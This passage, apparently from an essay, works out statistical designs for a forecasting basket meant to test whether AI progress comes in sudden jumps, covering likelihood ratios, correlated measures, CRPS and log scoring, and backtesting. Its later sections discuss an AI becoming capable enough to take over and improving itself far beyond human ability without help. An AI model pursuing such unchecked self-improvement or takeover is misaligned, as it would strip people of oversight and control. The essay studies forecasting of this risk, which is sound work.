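| Jumps among 60 | Probability if the chance is 5% | Probability if the chance is 15% | Likelihood ratio |
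|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% | 1.1% | 21 to 1 for 5% |
| 5 | 10% | 5.4% | 1.9 to 1 for 5% |
| 6 | 4.9% | 8.8% | 1.8 to 1 for 15% |
| 7 | 2.0% | 12% | 6 to 1 for 15% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 14% | 68 to 1 for 15% |

The judge should publish the exact count as well as the winner. Knowing only that the basket passed the cut-off favours a 15% chance by about 27 to 1, but if the count was exactly seven, the ratio is only 6 to 1. The cut-off also produces a winner when both priors are wrong. If the real chance is 10%, the "often" prior wins 39% of the time, and a count near six would be more informative than the verdict.

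Sixty measures is close to the smallest useful number. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct prior takes, on average, about 43 independent measures if 15% is right and 59 if 5% is right. If only 30 of the 60 come from crowded fields, and the priors disagree only about those, the typical odds fall to about 8 to 1 if 15% is right and 5 to 1 if 5% is right.

### When one discovery moves the whole basket

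Those figures don't hold if the measures move together, which can easily happen, as Christiano's analysis of EfficientZero shows. He improvised a rule that counted a game if its score rose by more than 30 percentage points and by at least 50% more than in the previous round of progress. About eight of the Atari games qualified, and all of those gains came from a single program.

With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of measures, the design effect reduces 60 measures to

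60 ÷ (1 + 59 × 0.1) ≈ 9

independent ones. The averages are still three and nine, but the count varies much more. If the underlying rate of jumps varies from period to period according to a beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown probability, the cut-off performs like this:

| Cut-off | Passes if the chance is 5% | Passes if the chance is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more, independent measures | 3% | 82% |
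| 7 or more, correlation 0.1 | 16% | 55% |
| 15 or more, correlation 0.1 | 3% | 20% |

Raising the cut-off to 15 brings lucky passes back to 3%, but the "often" prior would then usually lose even if it were right.

The organisers can reduce the problem by grouping in advance any measures that are likely to share a cause, such as all tests run on the same language models, and counting each group once. They can also fill the basket from a wider range of technologies. Three measures from each of 20 unrelated technologies, with a correlation of 0.3 within each technology and none between them, give about as much information as 38 independent measures. But most of those technologies would have nothing to do with AI, and Bensinger would ask, as he did about bridges, why jumps in them should count as evidence about AI.

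### Scoring whole distributions

A count of jumps shows only whether each measure jumped. If the forecasters give a full probability distribution for each result, the judge can also learn from results that fall short of a jump.

Scoring the exact results can require far fewer measures than counting jumps. For example, if one bell curve is 1.59 times as wide as another with the same centre, a result with a 5% chance under the narrow curve has a 15% chance under the wide one, as in the basket. A judge who counts jumps then needs about 59 independent measures to reach 20 to 1 when the narrow curve is right, and 43 when the wide one is. Applying the log score to the exact results reduces those numbers to about 19 and 10. Christiano had this kind of difference in width in mind when he said that EfficientZero would be evidence for Yudkowsky if Yudkowsky's forecasts were just "a bit more spread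 out" than his own. Scoring exact results doesn't have this advantage if the two sides agree about ordinary results and differ only about rare leaps.

The log score is harsh on anyone who draws a curve too narrowly. A common alternative is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − I(x))² dx

F(x) is the forecaster's probability that the result will be *x* or lower, and I(x) is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. The score in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, and lower is better. The judge should first convert all results to years of progress at the old rate, or the measures with the largest numbers will dominate.

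In a simple case, ordinary progress is worth two years and a jump is worth ten. The forecasts differ only for thresholds in the eight-year range between them. If there is no jump, the forecaster who gave it a 5% chance receives a penalty of 0.05² × 8 = 0.02, and the one who gave it 15% receives 0.18. If there is a jump, the penalties are 7.22 and 5.78.

Under the CRPS, errors about ordinary progress can outweigh errors about jumps. Consider a case where the true chance of a jump is 15%, and ordinary results and jumps each have a standard deviation of one year. A forecaster who puts the chance of a jump at 5% scores about 0.07 worse per measure, on average, than a perfect forecast. One who gets that chance right but expects ordinary progress to be a year faster than it is scores about 0.20 worse. The second forecaster would rank lower, although the test was supposed to be about jumps.

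A weighted version counts some thresholds more than others. If the judge counts only thresholds above five years, the first forecaster loses about 0.04 and the second almost nothing. The weighting doesn't bring back the forecaster's dilemma, because the judge still scores every measure, including those that showed no leap, and penalises anyone who keeps predicting leaps that don't happen.

Weighting can't create more jumps, however, so the result still depends on a handful of events. Like the Brier score, the CRPS is also insensitive to very small probabilities. In the simple case, a forecaster who says 0.1% when the true probability is 1% scores less than 0.001 worse, on average, than one who says 1%. The log score is still better for evaluating forecasts of the jumps, with the CRPS as a check on everything else.

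### Testing on the past

A basket takes two or three years to produce results, but a test on old data could take an afternoon. Yudkowsky suggested that betting would be easier if both men knew only the values for, say, 2010 and 2011, without seeing a graph. They would then forecast the following year's value and look up the answer.

The suggestion is useful because two values are a poor basis for a forecast, so people who see only two must rely mostly on their priors. If they saw thirty years of the series, they could read off how often it jumps, and their priors would hardly matter. The organisers could show different people two, five or twenty values from the same series and measure how quickly their forecasts converge as the number of values increases.

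The test is difficult to run because, as Yudkowsky recognised, the forecasters must not already know the field. Anyone who sees figures for Go programs up to 2014 knows what happened next. A forecaster who recognises just one series and gives its jump 90% instead of 5% gains log₂(0.90 ÷ 0.05), or about 4.2 bits, which is nearly as much as the whole basket of 60 would yield on average if 5% were right.

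Removing names, dates and units helps disguise a series, but people may still recognise a famous curve by its shape. They are more likely to remember a series that jumped than one that changed gradually, so discarding the series they recognise removes too many of the jumps and makes the "rarely" prior look better than it should.

Language models could make thousands of such forecasts for little money, but they have been trained on far more history than any person has read. Telling a model to ignore everything after 2011 does not remove what it learned from later text. A safer test uses only outcomes from after the model's training data ends and doesn't let the model use a search engine. Even then, the organisers need to check that developers haven't updated the model since. These restrictions leave a short stretch of recent history, in which many outcomes are tied to the same few advances.

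Old published forecasts avoid the memory problem because the forecasters didn't know the future, but the people judging them later do. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer needed ten trillion operations a second. He projected that supercomputers costing $10 million would reach this speed before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 by 2030. Yudkowsky took the first date as the implied forecast for human-level AI, which made it a failure. Christiano and Cotra thought Moravec meant the date for the cheaper machine, which made the forecast look quite good in 2021. To score a forecast like this, a judge has to choose one of the two readings, already knowing which side each favours.

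### An event outside the basket

A basket cannot include an event unlike anything anyone has measured. A reader of the 2021 conversations cited a study that found vaccines took an average of 29 years to develop. The fastest in the study, for rabies, took four years. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public in less than a year, helped by enormous spending and a new technique. Including more older vaccines would have made the 29-year average more precise but no better as a forecast.

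Yudkowsky thinks the basket will fail to capture AI's progress in a similar way. He compared benchmarks to animal speed. Someone who ranked species by speed a thousand years ago would have focused on cheetahs and falcons and ignored humans, who overtook them only after building machines. In his view, general intelligence has little effect on such measures until there is a great deal of it, and by then the outcome is nearly settled.

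Christiano replied that people should instead measure how well AI does the designers' work. He expected AI to become mediocre at research, and very valuable for it, years before it became good enough to take over. If so, measures of how much AI speeds up research belong in the basket and should give some warning. But Yudkowsky thought that once AI could replace humans in designing better machines, the world would already have ended or be about to. If he is right, the warning might come too late to settle anything.

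The measure closest to the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano is how long an AI would need to improve itself far beyond human ability without help. Christiano thought this time existed for every system and guessed that it was halving each year. As Cotra put it, Yudkowsky expected it to drop from infinity to a fairly small number, while Christiano expected it to drop from infinity to a fairly large number and then keep falling. Nobody has measured how it changes over time because, according to Christiano, the experiment would be a big engineering project and the self-improvement would be too slow to be useful.

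How much a successful test should change a forecast for such an event depends on how relevant the basket is. Take someone who gives the two priors equal weight, and so starts at 10% for a jump. If the basket favours 5% by 20 to 1, their estimate for another measure of the same kind falls to 5.5%. If they think there is only a 30% chance that the decisive step in AI behaves like those measures, and would otherwise keep their 10%, their estimate for that step becomes

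0.3 × 5.5% + 0.7 × 10% ≈ 8.6%
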